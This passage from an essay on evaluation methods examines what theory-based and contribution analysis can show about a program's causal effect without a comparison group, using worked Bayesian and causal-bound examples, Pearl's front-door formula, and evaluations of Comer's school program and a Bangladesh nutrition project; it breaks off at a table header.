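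Cartwright says that a causal conclusion follows if the evaluator has eliminated every alternative explanation, but she asks how anyone can be sure of having done so. She accepts that studies comparing groups have the advantage of estimating the size of an effect, at least for the people studied. She replies to skeptics that trials also depend on judgments no formula can settle, such as whether the groups came to differ in anything besides the treatment after the trial began. She establishes that causal knowledge about a single case does not logically require a matching case. In practice, though, evaluators often will not know enough about a particular program to do without one.

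### Contribution analysis

Many evaluators now use a version of this reasoning called contribution analysis, which John Mayne, a former official in Canada's Office of the Auditor General, introduced in 1999. Nielsen and Lemire (2026), in *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis*, reviewed Mayne's publications and 33 articles by others in evaluation journals. They found that Mayne first meant contribution analysis as a practical way to make monitoring data more useful to decision-makers, and only later proposed it as a way to answer causal questions about complex programs without a counterfactual design.

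Mayne's 2008 guide, ILAC's *Contribution Analysis*, which he wrote for an initiative on agricultural research, sets out six steps.

1. Decide on the causal question and how much confidence the decision requires. List the other likely influences, and ask whether a program of this size could plausibly make an important contribution.
2. Write down the program theory, including the assumptions behind each link and the risks to them.
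3. Gather existing evidence on the results, the assumptions and the other influences.
4. Assemble a "contribution story" from this evidence and look for its weak points, such as a link that has little evidence behind it or that the people involved dispute.
5. Collect new evidence on the weak points, for example through surveys, case studies, or records of how delivery varied between places.
6. Revise the story, and go back to step 4 if it is still weak.

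The evaluator may infer that the program contributed if the theory is sound, staff carried out the activities, the expected chain of results occurred, and other influences either made no significant contribution or the evaluator has accounted for their contribution. Most of these conditions resemble Connell and Kubisch's test, but the last is stricter because it covers the effects of an ordinary year of school as well as obvious changes in the surroundings.

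The guide is less strict about how to meet the condition. It says original research on outside influences is not realistic, but evaluators should make reasonable efforts to collect available information and opinions. In *Revisiting Contribution Analysis* (2019), Mayne argued that external causes have a "limited role" in reaching a contribution claim, and put more weight on a robust program theory and a causal narrative.

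This makes some sense given what Mayne meant by a contribution. In BetterEvaluation's *Remembering John Mayne*, the question is whether the program was a necessary part of a package of causes that together brought about the change. On this definition, other causes are often the program's partners rather than its rivals, just as oxygen in the room is no reason to doubt that striking a match lit it. But a trend that would have raised scores without any tutors is a rival, and an evaluator who spends most of the budget testing the links in the program's own theory may never find out how strong that trend was. The evaluator must confirm the program theory and also "account for other major influencing factors", as Befani and Mayne put it in a passage quoted in TASO's *Contribution analysis briefing*, and the second task can easily be the harder one.

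Even when an evaluator has done both well, "the program contributed" is a weaker claim than an estimate of effect. An estimate gives the size of the effect, so the charity can weigh it against the cost of the tutors or compare it with what a phonics app achieved. If the charity knows only that the tutors and the app both contributed, it still can't choose between them. Nor does the claim establish additionality, since a program can be a necessary part of the package that produced a result even if a different package would have produced the same result without the program. The ILAC guide warns that the traditional question of how far the program caused the outcome may be impossible to answer, and suggests asking instead whether it is reasonable to conclude that the program made a difference.

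The analysis also takes a lot of work to do properly. Nielsen and Lemire quote two experienced practitioners, Delahais and Toulemonde, who wrote that they could not promise a rigorous analysis of more than a few causal questions. The reviewers want the field to develop quality standards for contribution analysis.

### The steps that small-n methods share

In *Addressing Attribution of Cause and Effect in Small n Impact Evaluations*, White and Phillips (2012) found a shared core in four main methods: Scriven's elimination, Mayne's contribution analysis, process tracing, and realist evaluation. Process tracing reconstructs the events between a cause and its supposed effect, and realist evaluation examines for whom and in what conditions a program works. White and Phillips both worked at the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which funds studies of development programs and is better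 known for supporting large comparisons.

One of White and Phillips's examples is Oxfam's evaluation of its Fair Play for Africa campaign, which aimed, among other things, to get civil society groups to work together for better health care. Under their framework, an evaluator of such a campaign would first state the causal question, here whether any improvement in cooperation came from Oxfam's campaign, other groups' campaigns, or both. The evaluator would then set out the program theory, including the assumptions behind each link and the outside conditions that could affect it. Next, the evaluator would write a data plan specifying whom to interview and how to record and analyze what they say, partly to guard against the biases of participants and evaluators.

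The evaluator then puts the events in order, to avoid crediting a campaign with something that happened before it began. In Malawi, for example, a national campaign called Medicines for All had already brought groups together, and Oxfam's campaign built on that success. The evaluation found that overall Oxfam had improved cooperation, but that in some places others had already done significant work. A chronology can also show that people changed their behavior because they expected the campaign.

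White and Phillips want the rival hypotheses to be as detailed as the program theory. For each one, the evaluator should describe how it would have produced the outcome and what evidence would appear if it were true or false. The last step is to test every link in every explanation, including the program's own. They recommend four kinds of test from the political scientist Andrew Bennett:

- A "straw in the wind" makes an explanation somewhat more or less likely but cannot settle the matter.
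- A "hoop" test eliminates an explanation that fails it, but passing is not proof. If the registers show that the tutors never came, the tutoring did not raise anyone's score.
- A "smoking gun" confirms an explanation if it turns up, while its absence only weakens the explanation. Oxfam's evaluators looked for things like a leading politician using one of the campaign's slogans.
- A "doubly decisive" test confirms one explanation and eliminates all the others.

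Scriven presents his method as making no reference to counterfactuals. White and Phillips disagree with him, writing that explanations of this kind "include implicit counterfactuals". To reject the rival explanation that African groups were already coming together, an evaluator has to work out what they would have done without Oxfam and show that this doesn't fit what happened. The rival hypothesis describes events without the program's influence, as a comparison group does in an experiment. But the evaluator has to write this description instead of observing what happened to real people, so a poor description gives the evaluation a poor counterfactual.

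### How much a weak rival is worth

An evaluator can therefore make a program look successful by ruling out a rival explanation that was weak from the start. Suppose the charity's evaluator initially thinks two explanations are equally likely. Either the tutoring raised scores, or it added nothing and something else raised them. The evidence is the full pattern in the program theory: good attendance, rising fluency, more reading at home and higher scores in June. If the tutoring worked, the probability of this pattern was 0.9.

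Now suppose the rival is that the June test was easier than the September one. An easier test would raise scores, but it wouldn't make children borrow more library books, so the pattern has a probability of only 0.1 under this rival. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability that the tutoring worked:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90

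The evaluator can report 90 percent confidence. But if the rival is that the children were improving anyway, as nine-year-olds do, most of the same pattern would appear without any help from the tutors. Give it a probability of 0.7 under this rival:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.56

The evidence is the same, and belief has moved from 50 percent to 56.

| Rival explanation | Probability of the pattern under the rival | Belief that tutoring worked if the pattern appears | Belief if it does not appear |
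|---|---|---|---|
| The June test was easier | 0.1 | 90% | 10% |
| The children were improving anyway | 0.7 | 56% | 25% |

The last column is more encouraging for theory-based evaluation. Against the strong rival, a complete pattern raises the evaluator's belief by only six points, but a broken one lowers it by 25. Checking the links is therefore much better for discovering that a program has failed than for showing that it succeeded.

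More evidence of the same kind would raise the evaluator's confidence only slowly. Each observation with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 multiplies the odds in favor of the tutoring by about 1.29, so the evaluator would need nine such observations to get past 90 percent. The observations would also have to be independent, and measures of reading rarely are, because a child who is reading better for any reason will tend to read faster, borrow more books and score higher.

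Leaving the strong rival explanation off the list distorts the conclusion more than underrating it does. Suppose the true starting probabilities are 50 percent that the tutoring worked, 25 percent that the test was easier and 25 percent that the children were improving anyway. An evaluator who considers all three explanations will end up 69 percent confident that the tutoring worked. An evaluator who follows the same procedure just as carefully but never thinks of the third will end up 95 percent confident.

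Elimination is still useful despite this objection, but the evaluator should start with the rival explanation most likely to have produced the same evidence, then look for evidence that would be improbable if that rival were true. The forty uncommon words are a good example, because children who were only improving with age would be very unlikely to learn the taught words so much faster than the others. The evaluator also needs a basis for the figure of 0.7. The best way to find out how often nine-year-olds show this pattern without a tutor is to observe some who don't have one, which means using a comparison group.

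### Where the list can be closed

Elimination works best when an outcome has few possible causes, people have studied those causes many times, and each cause leaves a different trace. Pathologists and accident investigators often have all these advantages. Elimination also works when the outcome would be very unlikely without the program, as when a village spends less time fetching water after getting its own supply. Scriven argues that showing that food or shelter benefits people who need it immediately is no harder than showing that shells killed soldiers. He is surely right about many programs of that kind, and insisting on a comparison group for them would waste time.

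His other favorite example supports the strong claim less well. As he says, scientists established that smoking causes lung cancer without a randomized experiment on people, but the studies that convinced them compared smokers with nonsmokers. These studies show that researchers can do without random assignment when the effect is large and the evidence extensive, but not that they can do without a comparison.

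Scriven himself says that benefits are harder to establish when they are small, slow or impossible to observe case by case, and that an experiment may be appropriate for some such programs. School tutoring is like this, as are most of the job-training schemes that Weiss discussed. Many influences push the outcome in the same direction, and several leave no separate trace. An evaluator can check whether another charity visited the school or whether the class got a new teacher. But if the children were improving anyway, the main evidence of that would be the improvement itself, which the evaluator is trying to explain.

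Ruling out rival explanations can answer some questions about a program's effects but not others. Invoices can show that a research grant paid for a piece of equipment, and a dated notebook can show that the researchers used it to get their result. But whether they would have found the money elsewhere depends on applications they never had to write. A letter from another funder offering or refusing to pay would be strong evidence, but it would exist only if the researchers had asked.

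## What observing every link in a causal chain can prove

A program theory divides a large causal claim into many small ones that are easier to accept. It takes some trust to accept that a tutor raised Sam's score, but much less to accept that the tutor corrected his vowels and that he then misread fewer words. Many evaluators hope that if they follow a program closely enough, they will see it cause its effect. How much certainty the small claims add up to is partly a mathematical question. Dawid, Humphreys and Musio (2022) answered it in *Bounding Causes of Effects With Mediators* for much better conditions than an evaluator is likely to have, and described their results as "largely negative".

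### What a perfect trial leaves open

In their example, researchers test a medicine for schoolchildren in a randomized experiment so large that chance doesn't affect the results. A third of the children are healthy without the medicine, and two-thirds are healthy with it. Ann took the medicine and is healthy. Her probability of causation is the probability that she would have been ill without it.

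The trial does not settle this, because nobody can observe the same child both with and without the medicine. The two populations below, each of 300 children, would produce the same trial results.

| | Medicine harms nobody | Medicine harms as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy only with the medicine | 100 | 200 |
| Healthy only without it | 0 | 100 |
| Healthy either way | 100 | 0 |
| Ill either way | 100 | 0 |
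| Total healthy if all take it | 200 | 200 |
| Total healthy if none take it | 100 | 100 |
| Probability that it helped a healthy child who took it | 50% | 100% |

Other mixtures of children give every value between 50 and 100 percent, and a larger trial would not narrow the range. In general, if p₁ is the success rate with the program and p₀ is the rate without it, the limits are:

(p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁ ≤ probability of causation ≤ (1 − p₀) ÷ p₁

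The lower limit is the average effect divided by the success rate under treatment, or zero if the average effect is negative. For Ann it is (2/3 − 1/3) ÷ 2/3 = 1/2. The medicine adds 100 healthy children in 300, so it must have helped at least 100 of the 200 who took it and are healthy. There is also an upper limit, which cannot exceed 1, because the medicine cannot help more children than would have been ill without it. If researchers knew that the medicine never harmed anyone, Ann's probability would be exactly 50 percent. But the trial cannot rule out harm, because benefits to some children could hide harm to others.

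The lower limit can be high when the outcome is rare without the cause. Musio and Dawid (2023), in *Individual Causation with Biased Data*, consider a 20-year-old man who developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, soon after a COVID-19 vaccination. Using data from a Nordic study, they calculate a probability of at least 97 percent that the vaccine caused his illness. Only about 3 in 10,000 such men develop myocarditis after this vaccine, but the probability is high because the condition was much rarer without it. As with Cartwright's emetic, the confidence comes from knowing what happens to people who did not receive the supposed cause.

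### Adding links to the chain

Suppose the researchers can also observe the steps between the medicine and Ann's health. Dawid and colleagues assume that the medicine works only through these steps, one after another, and that the researchers know exactly how strongly each step affects the next.

The average effect of the medicine on health is then the product of the average effects at each link. If we have observed every step, the probability that the medicine caused Ann's health is the product of the probabilities that each step caused the next. If any step would have happened anyway, the medicine made no difference to the steps that followed.

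For five identical links to produce a total effect of about a third, each must have an average effect of about 0.8, because 0.8⁵ is about 0.33. In the symmetrical version of the example, each step occurs about 90 percent of the time if the previous one has occurred, and about 10 percent of the time if it has not. When two consecutive steps both occur, the probability that the first caused the second is at least 0.8 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.89. Over five links, this lower limit falls to 0.89⁵, or about 0.56.

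The table extends the calculation to other chains, assuming that the researchers observe every step and that all of them occur as predicted.

| Number of links | Average effect at each link | Lower limit for each link | Lower limit for the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| 15 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.57 |
| Unlimited | Approaches 1 | Approaches 1 | 0.58 |

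The final figure is the square root of 1/3, and the upper limit stays at 1 throughout. Weiss divided her job-training program into fifteen steps. If an evaluator saw every step in a chain that long go to plan, the lower limit would rise from 50 to 57 percent. Dividing the process into more steps makes each link more convincing, but it also adds places where the next step might have happened anyway.

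An evaluator who can check only one step in a chain of identical links should choose one in the middle. The steps near either end are easier to predict from the treatment or the outcome, so observing them adds less.

### Choosing one informative step

A single observation can prove more than an unlimited number of identical links. Suppose a doctor prescribes the medicine to Ann, and the question is whether the prescription caused her recovery. The prescription is necessary for taking the medicine because nobody can get it without one, and taking the medicine is sufficient for recovery because everyone who takes it recovers.

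To match the original trial, suppose half of 300 children with prescriptions take the medicine. All 150 of them are healthy afterward, but 50 would have been healthy anyway. Of the 150 who don't take it, 50 are healthy. That makes 200 healthy children, 100 of whom owe their health to the prescription. If we don't know whether Ann, who is healthy, took the medicine, the probability that she owes her health to the prescription is exactly 50 percent. If we know she took it, the probability rises to 100 ÷ 150, or two-thirds, because 100 of the 150 children who took it would otherwise have been ill. The upper and lower limits on her probability are now equal.

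Ann could not have taken the medicine without the prescription, so the only doubt is about the second link, because a third of children recover without taking anything. Neither knowing that she took the medicine nor any further observation along the chain can remove this doubt.

Dawid and colleagues prove that this arrangement gives the highest lower limit that evidence from any such chain can provide. The limit is 1 − p₀, the share of people who would fail without the program, so it is low when most participants would succeed anyway. Suppose a trial finds that 60 percent of nine-year-olds reach the expected reading standard without a tutor and 70 percent reach it with one. The trial alone shows that, for a tutored child who reaches the standard, the probability that the tutor was the cause is at least 14 percent. Even the most favorable evidence about intermediate steps could raise that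 lower limit only to 40 percent, so it could not show that the tutor was more likely than not the cause.

Reversing the arrangement makes the intermediate observation useless. If taking a medicine guarantees good health, and a child needs good health to do well at school, then a child who took the medicine and did well at school must have been healthy, so measuring her health adds no information.

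### When a step is missing

Suppose instead that Ann recovered but never took the medicine. She could not have gotten it without a prescription, so the prescription made no difference to whether she took it. If the prescription can affect her health only through the medicine, the probability that it caused her recovery is zero.

One missing step can therefore rule out the proposed causal chain, but observing every step does not prove that the program caused the outcome. Of the tests that White and Phillips recommend, a chain can supply a hoop test but generally not a smoking gun. This fits the earlier finding that checking a program theory against a strong rival is better at exposing failure than at confirming success.

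Evaluators still have to know that the program could affect the outcome only through the missing step. If the prescription appointment also persuaded Ann's parents to improve her diet, it might have helped her even though she took no medicine. Evaluators also need to know that the program cannot prevent the step. If it can, the program could have worked by preventing it, and the upper limit could be as high as 1.

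A similar asymmetry applies to average effects. Blackwell and colleagues consider a randomized experiment in which the treatment can move the intermediate outcome in only one direction. If tutoring raises the share of fluent pupils by 5 percentage points and never makes anyone less fluent, the gain in fluency cannot have changed the pass rate by more than 5 percentage points. But even a large gain in fluency would not show that fluency had raised the pass rate at all.

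### What the evaluator has to know already

The calculations for Ann depend on favorable assumptions:

- The treatment, each step and the outcome either occur or do not.
- The treatment works only through the chain, and each step depends only on the one before it.
- No hidden factor affects more than one of the treatment, the steps and the outcome.
- Researchers know from extensive data how often each step occurs with and without the one before it.
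- Ann responds like the people in those data.

Researchers can partly test these assumptions. Once two groups have reached the same step, differences between them at earlier steps should not help predict what happens next. If they do, something is wrong with the model, but passing the test does not prove the model right.

The first assumption matters least. *Bounding the probability of causality under ordinal outcomes* (Sun, Shi and Zhao, 2024) extends the analysis to outcomes with several ordered levels, such as the severity of a headache. It also finds that knowing how an intermediate step generally works, without observing that step in Ann's case, lowers the upper limit but doesn't change the lower one. In one example, the range narrows from 0.71–1 to 0.71–0.89. That would help someone who doubts the treatment more than someone who wants to credit it.

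A theory-based evaluation without a comparison group usually lacks data on how often the outcome occurs without the program. If the charity knows only that 70 percent of its tutored pupils reached the reading standard, the success rate with tutoring (p₁) is 0.7, but the rate without it (p₀) is unknown. The probability that tutoring made the difference for one successful pupil could then be anything from 0 to 1. Records of attendance and fluency do not narrow this range unless the charity also knows how often pupils become fluent without a tutor.

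Such an evaluation can provide some evidence about later links by comparing tutored pupils who became fluent with those who did not. But supportive parents may improve both fluency and test scores, which would violate the third assumption. The first link requires evidence about pupils without tutors, although general knowledge can sometimes provide it. For example, an evaluator may reasonably assume that hardly anyone learns the tutors' forty uncommon words elsewhere.

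If the third assumption is wrong, the resulting estimate can be worse than none. Musio and Dawid invent a population with two equally common types of people. The treatment raises the success rate from 20 to 80 percent in the first type, most of whom receive it, and lowers it from 80 to 20 percent in the second type, most of whom do not. An analyst who ignores the types will find a success rate of 68 percent in both the treated and untreated groups, and will put the probability of causation between 0 and 0.47, when the correct range is 0.71 to 1.

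In another invented case, the correct range is 0 to 0.21. An analyst who ignores both a hidden factor and an intermediate step gets 0.29 to 0.97. Adding data on the intermediate step while still ignoring the hidden factor narrows the range to 0.24 to 0.59, which is still entirely outside the correct range. Musio and Dawid chose these numbers to show how serious the problem can be, so the example is not evidence of how often it occurs. It does show why evaluators should not treat a more detailed program theory as protection against selection bias.

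### What would narrow the range more

The same mathematics limits what an experimentalist can say about a single case. Even a perfect trial can only place Ann's probability between 50 and 100 percent. A small average effect also doesn't prove that a program did nothing for a particular person. In the reading example, with success rates of 60 and 70 percent, the probability that the tutor caused one child's success is between 14 and 57 percent, so it could still be more than half.

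Background characteristics can narrow the range more than intermediate outcomes can. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) gives an example in which treatment raises the overall recovery rate from 18 to 36 percent, so the probability that treatment caused a treated person's recovery is between 0.5 and 1. The population contains two equally large groups. Treatment raises recovery from 12 to 60 percent in one group and lowers it from 24 to 12 percent in the other.

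Ann's range becomes 0.8 to 1 if she belongs to the first group and 0 to 1 if she belongs to the second. Even if nobody knows which group she belongs to, the information about the groups narrows her range to 0.67 to 1, because people who recover after treatment come disproportionately from the group it helps.

Knowing a characteristic can in principle raise the probability to 1, even with the original figures of one-third and two-thirds. Suppose a blood test before treatment shows that two-thirds of the children have an infection, and none of those children would be healthy without the medicine. If Ann had the infection, took the medicine and is healthy, the medicine must have helped her. Dawid and colleagues use an extreme case like this to show what is possible, and don't suggest that such a clean division is likely. They conclude that researchers typically gain more from learning when and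 for whom a treatment works than from learning about its intermediate steps.

For the charity, that might mean finding out which pupils rarely catch up without help. If Sam's September results place him in that group, his improvement is better evidence that the tutor helped than the same improvement in a child who was already progressing well. The charity would still need records of similar children without tutors to identify the group.

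Combining a trial with data on people's own choices can also establish the cause in a single case. In a hypothetical aspirin trial from Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 12 percent of people recover from a headache without the drug and 30 percent recover with it. If someone took aspirin and recovered, these results put the probability that the aspirin was the cause between 0.6 and 1. Suppose a survey of similar people who chose for themselves finds that 12 percent of everyone surveyed both skipped the aspirin and recovered. They account for everyone who would recover without the drug, so nobody who chose aspirin would have recovered without it. If Ann chose aspirin and recovered, the aspirin was therefore the cause.

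### Using a mechanism to remove selection bias

Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, proved that data on an intermediate outcome can sometimes reveal the average effect of a treatment, even when an unmeasured factor influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare. This result, the front-door formula, is the best mathematical support for using program theory to estimate an effect without random assignment.

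Suppose families signed up 200 of 400 pupils for tutoring. Families that give more support at home are more likely to sign up, and their children are more likely to pass the June test, but nobody has measured home support. Tutoring affects test results only by giving pupils regular practice. Some untutored pupils also get that practice at a school reading club.

| Group | Pupils | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
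| Tutored, regular practice | 160 | 72% |
| Tutored, no regular practice | 40 | 52% |
| Untutored, regular practice | 40 | 48% |
| Untutored, no regular practice | 160 | 28% |

Overall, 68 percent of tutored pupils pass, compared with 32 percent of the others. The difference of 36 percentage points includes the effect of home support. The front-door calculation removes that effect in three steps.

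1. Compare how often the two groups practice. The rate is 80 percent with tutoring and 20 percent without it, a difference of 60 points.
2. Compare pupils who practice with pupils who do not, separately among the tutored and the untutored. Practice raises the pass rate by 20 points in each group, so the average is also 20.
3. Multiply the two effects: 0.60 × 20 = 12 points.

The other 24 points came from home support. The second step avoids this bias because, among pupils with the same tutoring status, home support is unrelated to practice in this example. In symbols, with X for tutoring, Z for practice and Y for passing, Pearl's formula is:

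Pr(Y if everyone had X = x) = Σ_z Pr(z | x) × [Σ_x′ Pr(Y | x′, z) × Pr(x′)]

The sum in brackets gives the pass rate at each level of practice, averaged over tutored and untutored pupils. The outer sum weights those pass rates by how often tutoring, or its absence, leads to each level of practice.

The formula requires three conditions. All of the treatment's effect must pass through the measured intermediate outcome. No unmeasured factor may influence both the treatment and that outcome. Among people with the same treatment status, no unmeasured factor may influence both the intermediate and final outcomes.

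Pearl used the example of smoking, which might cause lung cancer through tar deposits, while an unmeasured gene might cause both cancer and a craving for nicotine. The calculation of smoking's effect works only if smoking can cause cancer only through tar and the gene affects tar only through smoking. Pearl acknowledged that researchers usually cannot test such assumptions in observational studies.

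These assumptions are hard to believe for the tutoring scheme. Tutoring might raise scores by improving a child's confidence in tests as well as through practice. Parents who sign their child up probably also make sure that the child practices. Home support would then affect both practice and scores, and the second step's estimate of the effect of practice would include some of the effect of home support.

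The formula also requires data on untreated cases. Two of the four rows in the table describe untutored pupils, and without those rows the charity could not tell how much practice these pupils get or how often they pass. Pearl's definition requires data on every combination of treatment and intermediate outcome.

Programs that nobody can receive without signing up are an exception. In *Front-door Difference-in-Differences Estimators*, Glynn and Kashin show that researchers can estimate the effect on those who sign up by studying only that group, provided that some of them never take part. The simplest version multiplies the share who take part by the difference in outcomes between those who do and those who don't. It assumes that signing up has no effect by itself and that participants and nonparticipants would have had similar outcomes without the program. Glynn and Kashin consider the second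 assumption reasonable only in limited circumstances, so they also subtract the difference that existed before the program.

Suppose that 32 of the charity's 40 pupils attend and eight never come. The attenders' average score rises from 51 to 63.25, while the others' average rises from 46 to 57. The simple estimate multiplies the share who attend, 0.8, by the final gap of 6.25 points, which gives 5 points. Subtracting the original 5-point gap from the final one leaves 1.25, and 0.8 × 1.25 gives 1 point, the true effect in this invented example. The subtraction works because the two groups would have improved equally without tutors, which the charity could not verify from these scores alone.

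Glynn and Kashin tested the method on a large American job-training study that also had a randomized experiment. They found that it could recover the experimental result using data only on people who had signed up, with those who received no training serving as the comparison group. If all forty of the charity's pupils had attended, the charity would have had no such group.

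## White's six principles and three evaluations that had a comparison group

Some evaluations have tested the links in a program theory and also followed a comparison group. Readers can use them to check the strong claim by considering what the evidence about the links suggests on its own, then seeing whether the comparison agrees. Two of these evaluations cover the same school reform plan. The third covers a nutrition project in Bangladesh. Its evaluator, Howard White, later drew on it for a set of principles for theory-based evaluation.

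### Comer's program in Prince George's County

James Comer, a child psychiatrist at Yale, developed his School Development Program while working with elementary schools that served minority students in cities. Each school forms three teams. The first, made up of administrators, teachers, other staff and parents, writes and monitors an improvement plan. The second, which includes counselors, nurses and psychologists, helps students with special needs. The third involves parents in running the school. The adults are supposed to put students' needs above their own, solve problems instead of finding fault, and decide by consensus instead of voting. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews programs, the program theory is that relationships and the social climate improve first, then the academic focus becomes stronger, and then students' behavior and achievement improve.

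Cook, the critic of theory-based evaluation, was the first author of both school studies, and both are subtitled "A Theory-Based Evaluation". The first, *Comer's School Development Program in Prince George's County, Maryland* (Cook, Habib and colleagues, 1999), was a randomized experiment in 23 middle schools. The researchers repeatedly surveyed more than 12,000 students and 2,000 staff.

Students in the Comer schools changed no more than students in the control schools. The Comer schools had implemented some of the program's central elements better than the control schools, but not most of them. Cook and colleagues thought this probably explained the disappointing result. Quasi-experimental analyses of the data suggested that the theory might be right about many of the psychological and social changes it predicted, though not about achievement. Achievement rose in schools with a more explicit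 academic focus, so Cook and colleagues recommended making that focus as central to the theory as social climate.

Comparison with the control schools showed that the program as delivered had made no detectable difference to students, which is the most important fact for a school board. Without those schools, an evaluator would have known only that delivery was patchy and that much of the theory seemed to hold, and would naturally have reported that the program was sound and needed better delivery. That may be true, and it is close to what Cook and colleagues concluded.

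The evidence for the theory is also weaker than the evidence for that null result, because nobody randomly assigned schools a good climate or an academic focus. An excellent principal could have produced the climate, the focus and the rising scores.

Evaluators need to compare delivery as well as outcomes, as a later trial of Comer's program in Detroit showed. The research company Abt Associates found no detectable differences in outcomes between Comer schools and randomized control schools. According to Datta, in *Avoiding Unwarranted Death by Evaluation*, the evaluators also spent five years recording what the comparison schools did. By the fifth year, those schools were using Comer's ideas about as much as the Comer schools were. An evaluator who visited only the Comer schools would have credited the program with practices that were spreading through the city anyway.

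Datta warns of the opposite mistake. Someone who looked only at the outcomes would have condemned Comer's ideas, although children did better in schools that put more of them into practice, whichever group the school belonged to. She is right that comparing two sets of schools that use similar methods reveals little about the methods themselves. But well-run schools are probably better at both carrying out a plan and teaching, so the children's better results don't show that Comer's ideas produced them.

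### The same program in Chicago

In *Comer's School Development Program in Chicago*, Cook, Murphy and Hunt (2000) followed students in grades five to eight at 10 program schools and nine comparison schools over four years. This time the changes came roughly in the expected order. Students' ratings of the social climate improved soon after the program began. By the last two years, students and teachers in the program schools also saw more improvement in the academic climate than those in the comparison schools. By then the program schools had gained about 3 percentile points more in both reading and math.

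Students in the program schools also reported less acting out and more control over their anger, and they disapproved more of misbehavior. The program did not improve their mental health or increase their participation in activities that adults consider wholesome.

For a student near the middle of the range, 3 percentile points is about 0.08 standard deviations, slightly more than the average of 0.06 in the education trials that Lortie-Forgues and Inglis collected. Evidence about the links alone would have correctly suggested a gain in Chicago, but it could not have shown that the gain was this small.

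An evaluator would also have struggled to tell Chicago from Prince George's County by delivery alone. In both places, the Comer schools carried out more of the program than the control schools did but departed from the plan. With only the delivery records, the evaluator would have had to guess how far a school could depart from the plan and still get results. Cook and colleagues used the contrast between the two sites, the climate surveys, and an ethnographer's observations in the program schools to help explain the Chicago gains. They could do so because they had an estimate of the program's effect at each site.

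The Chicago estimate also has weaknesses. According to CrimeSolutions, the researchers started with four pilot schools that already had the program, then matched 20 others on past achievement and racial composition before assigning them at random. Five of the 24 dropped out, and the analysis combined the pilot schools with the randomized ones. Students in the program schools also started with lower test scores, so some of their extra gain may have been catching up that would have happened anyway.

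Reviewers have disagreed about what the two trials show. In 2015, CrimeSolutions reviewed both and rated the program "No Effects". In September 2021, it reviewed the Chicago study again with an updated scoring instrument and changed the rating to "Promising", citing the results on anger, acting out and attitudes to misbehavior. The change did not depend on any new trial. Comparison groups provide an estimate of a program's effect, but reviewers still have to judge which studies and outcomes should count.

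### Falling malnutrition in Bangladesh

In 1995 the World Bank approved a loan for the Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project, which eventually cost about $66 million. Bangladesh then had some of the highest rates of child malnutrition in the world. In each project area, local women weighed children under two every month and plotted their weights on a growth chart. Children who were severely underweight or growing too slowly received extra food for three months, and so did underweight pregnant women.

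The planners expected advice to do more good than food. They believed that harmful habits, such as eating less during pregnancy, caused at least as much malnutrition as poverty did. They expected that if mothers learned and adopted better habits, their children would be born heavier and grow faster.

The monitoring data showed high participation and a steep fall in severe malnutrition. According to the World Bank's *Project Performance Assessment Report Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005), these figures led to very positive early assessments. The Bank began preparing a national version before it had the results of the midterm evaluation. Later surveys by the project's official evaluators put the fall in severe malnutrition at 61 percent between 1996 and 2003, against a target of 40 percent, although moderate malnutrition rose.

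Comparisons with other parts of Bangladesh gave different results. The charity Save the Children and the government's evaluation department each surveyed areas inside and outside the project. The official evaluators also had control areas, and found a significant difference in malnutrition only at midterm. The World Bank's evaluation department reanalyzed the official data with a better comparison group, drawn from a national nutrition survey. It used propensity score matching, which pairs people in a program with outsiders who were about equally likely to have been in it, judging by their recorded characteristics.

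| Study | Severe malnutrition | Moderate malnutrition |
|---|---|---|
| Save the Children, 2002 | 11% in project areas, 12% outside | 35% in project areas, 36% outside |
| Government, 2004 | 14% in both | 13% in both |
| World Bank, midterm | 0.5 points lower in project areas | 2.5 points lower in project areas |
| World Bank, end of project | 0.2 points lower in project areas | 1.2 points lower in project areas |

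The World Bank's *Maintaining Momentum to 2015?*, the fuller account of this analysis, reports that most of the differences at the end of the project were not statistically significant and that the project had reduced malnutrition by at most 5 percent.

Children were getting better fed across the country. Rice harvests had grown quickly in the late 1990s, incomes were rising, and the real price of rice fell by 14 percent between the early and late 1990s and by another 15 percent by 2002. The World Bank called these changes a very plausible explanation for the improvement. Nobody tested this rival explanation with an experiment, and it could be wrong in its details. But the case against the project doesn't depend on it, because malnutrition was about as low where the project had never operated.

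In a reply in *Health Policy and Planning*, the nutrition specialists Levinson and Rohde (2005) criticized Save the Children for using neighboring subdistricts as controls. Advice could easily have spread to those subdistricts in five years, which would hide a real benefit. Save the Children also had no measurements from before the project, and subdistricts had differed widely at the start. Both objections to the survey are serious. The first applies less to the World Bank's national comparison group, but matching can balance only recorded differences.

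### Right steps, wrong cause

The advice to pregnant women shows how a program theory can pass its checks for the wrong reason. In project areas, the share of women who thought they should eat more during pregnancy rose by 28 percentage points. Women there also gained more weight during pregnancy than women had earlier in the project. Between the midterm and final surveys, the rate of low birth weight fell by 38 percent. An evaluator who followed only women in project areas would have seen these three changes, as the theory predicted.

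In the control areas, women's views about eating during pregnancy had not changed. Yet their weight gain improved more than in the project areas, and low birth weight fell by a similar amount. After adjusting for other differences, the World Bank estimated that the project had added about 1 kilogram to a mother's weight gain and between 20 and 80 grams to her baby's birth weight. For babies of poorly nourished mothers, the increase was around 270 grams.

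Connell and Kubisch's test might have prevented a mistake here, because cheaper rice is the kind of widespread change in context that they wanted evaluators to look for. But an evaluator who noticed the cheaper rice would still have needed to know how much of the improvement it explained, and the World Bank learned that from the control areas.

Before-and-after data can also hide a benefit. Children under one who received the extra food gained only about 0.1 standard deviations in weight for their age, but the national survey showed that Bangladeshi children of that age typically lost about 0.5 over three months. The World Bank therefore put the benefit of the food at about 0.6. This figure is rough, because the evaluators had difficulty constructing a suitable comparison for these children, and a child chosen during a bad spell of growth may recover a little without help. The benefit appeared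 to be even greater for the most malnourished children, so an average close to zero does not mean that the project helped nobody.

### Where the chain broke

The World Bank's evaluators also checked the project link by link, and found trouble almost everywhere after the first step.

| Link in the program theory | What the evaluators found |
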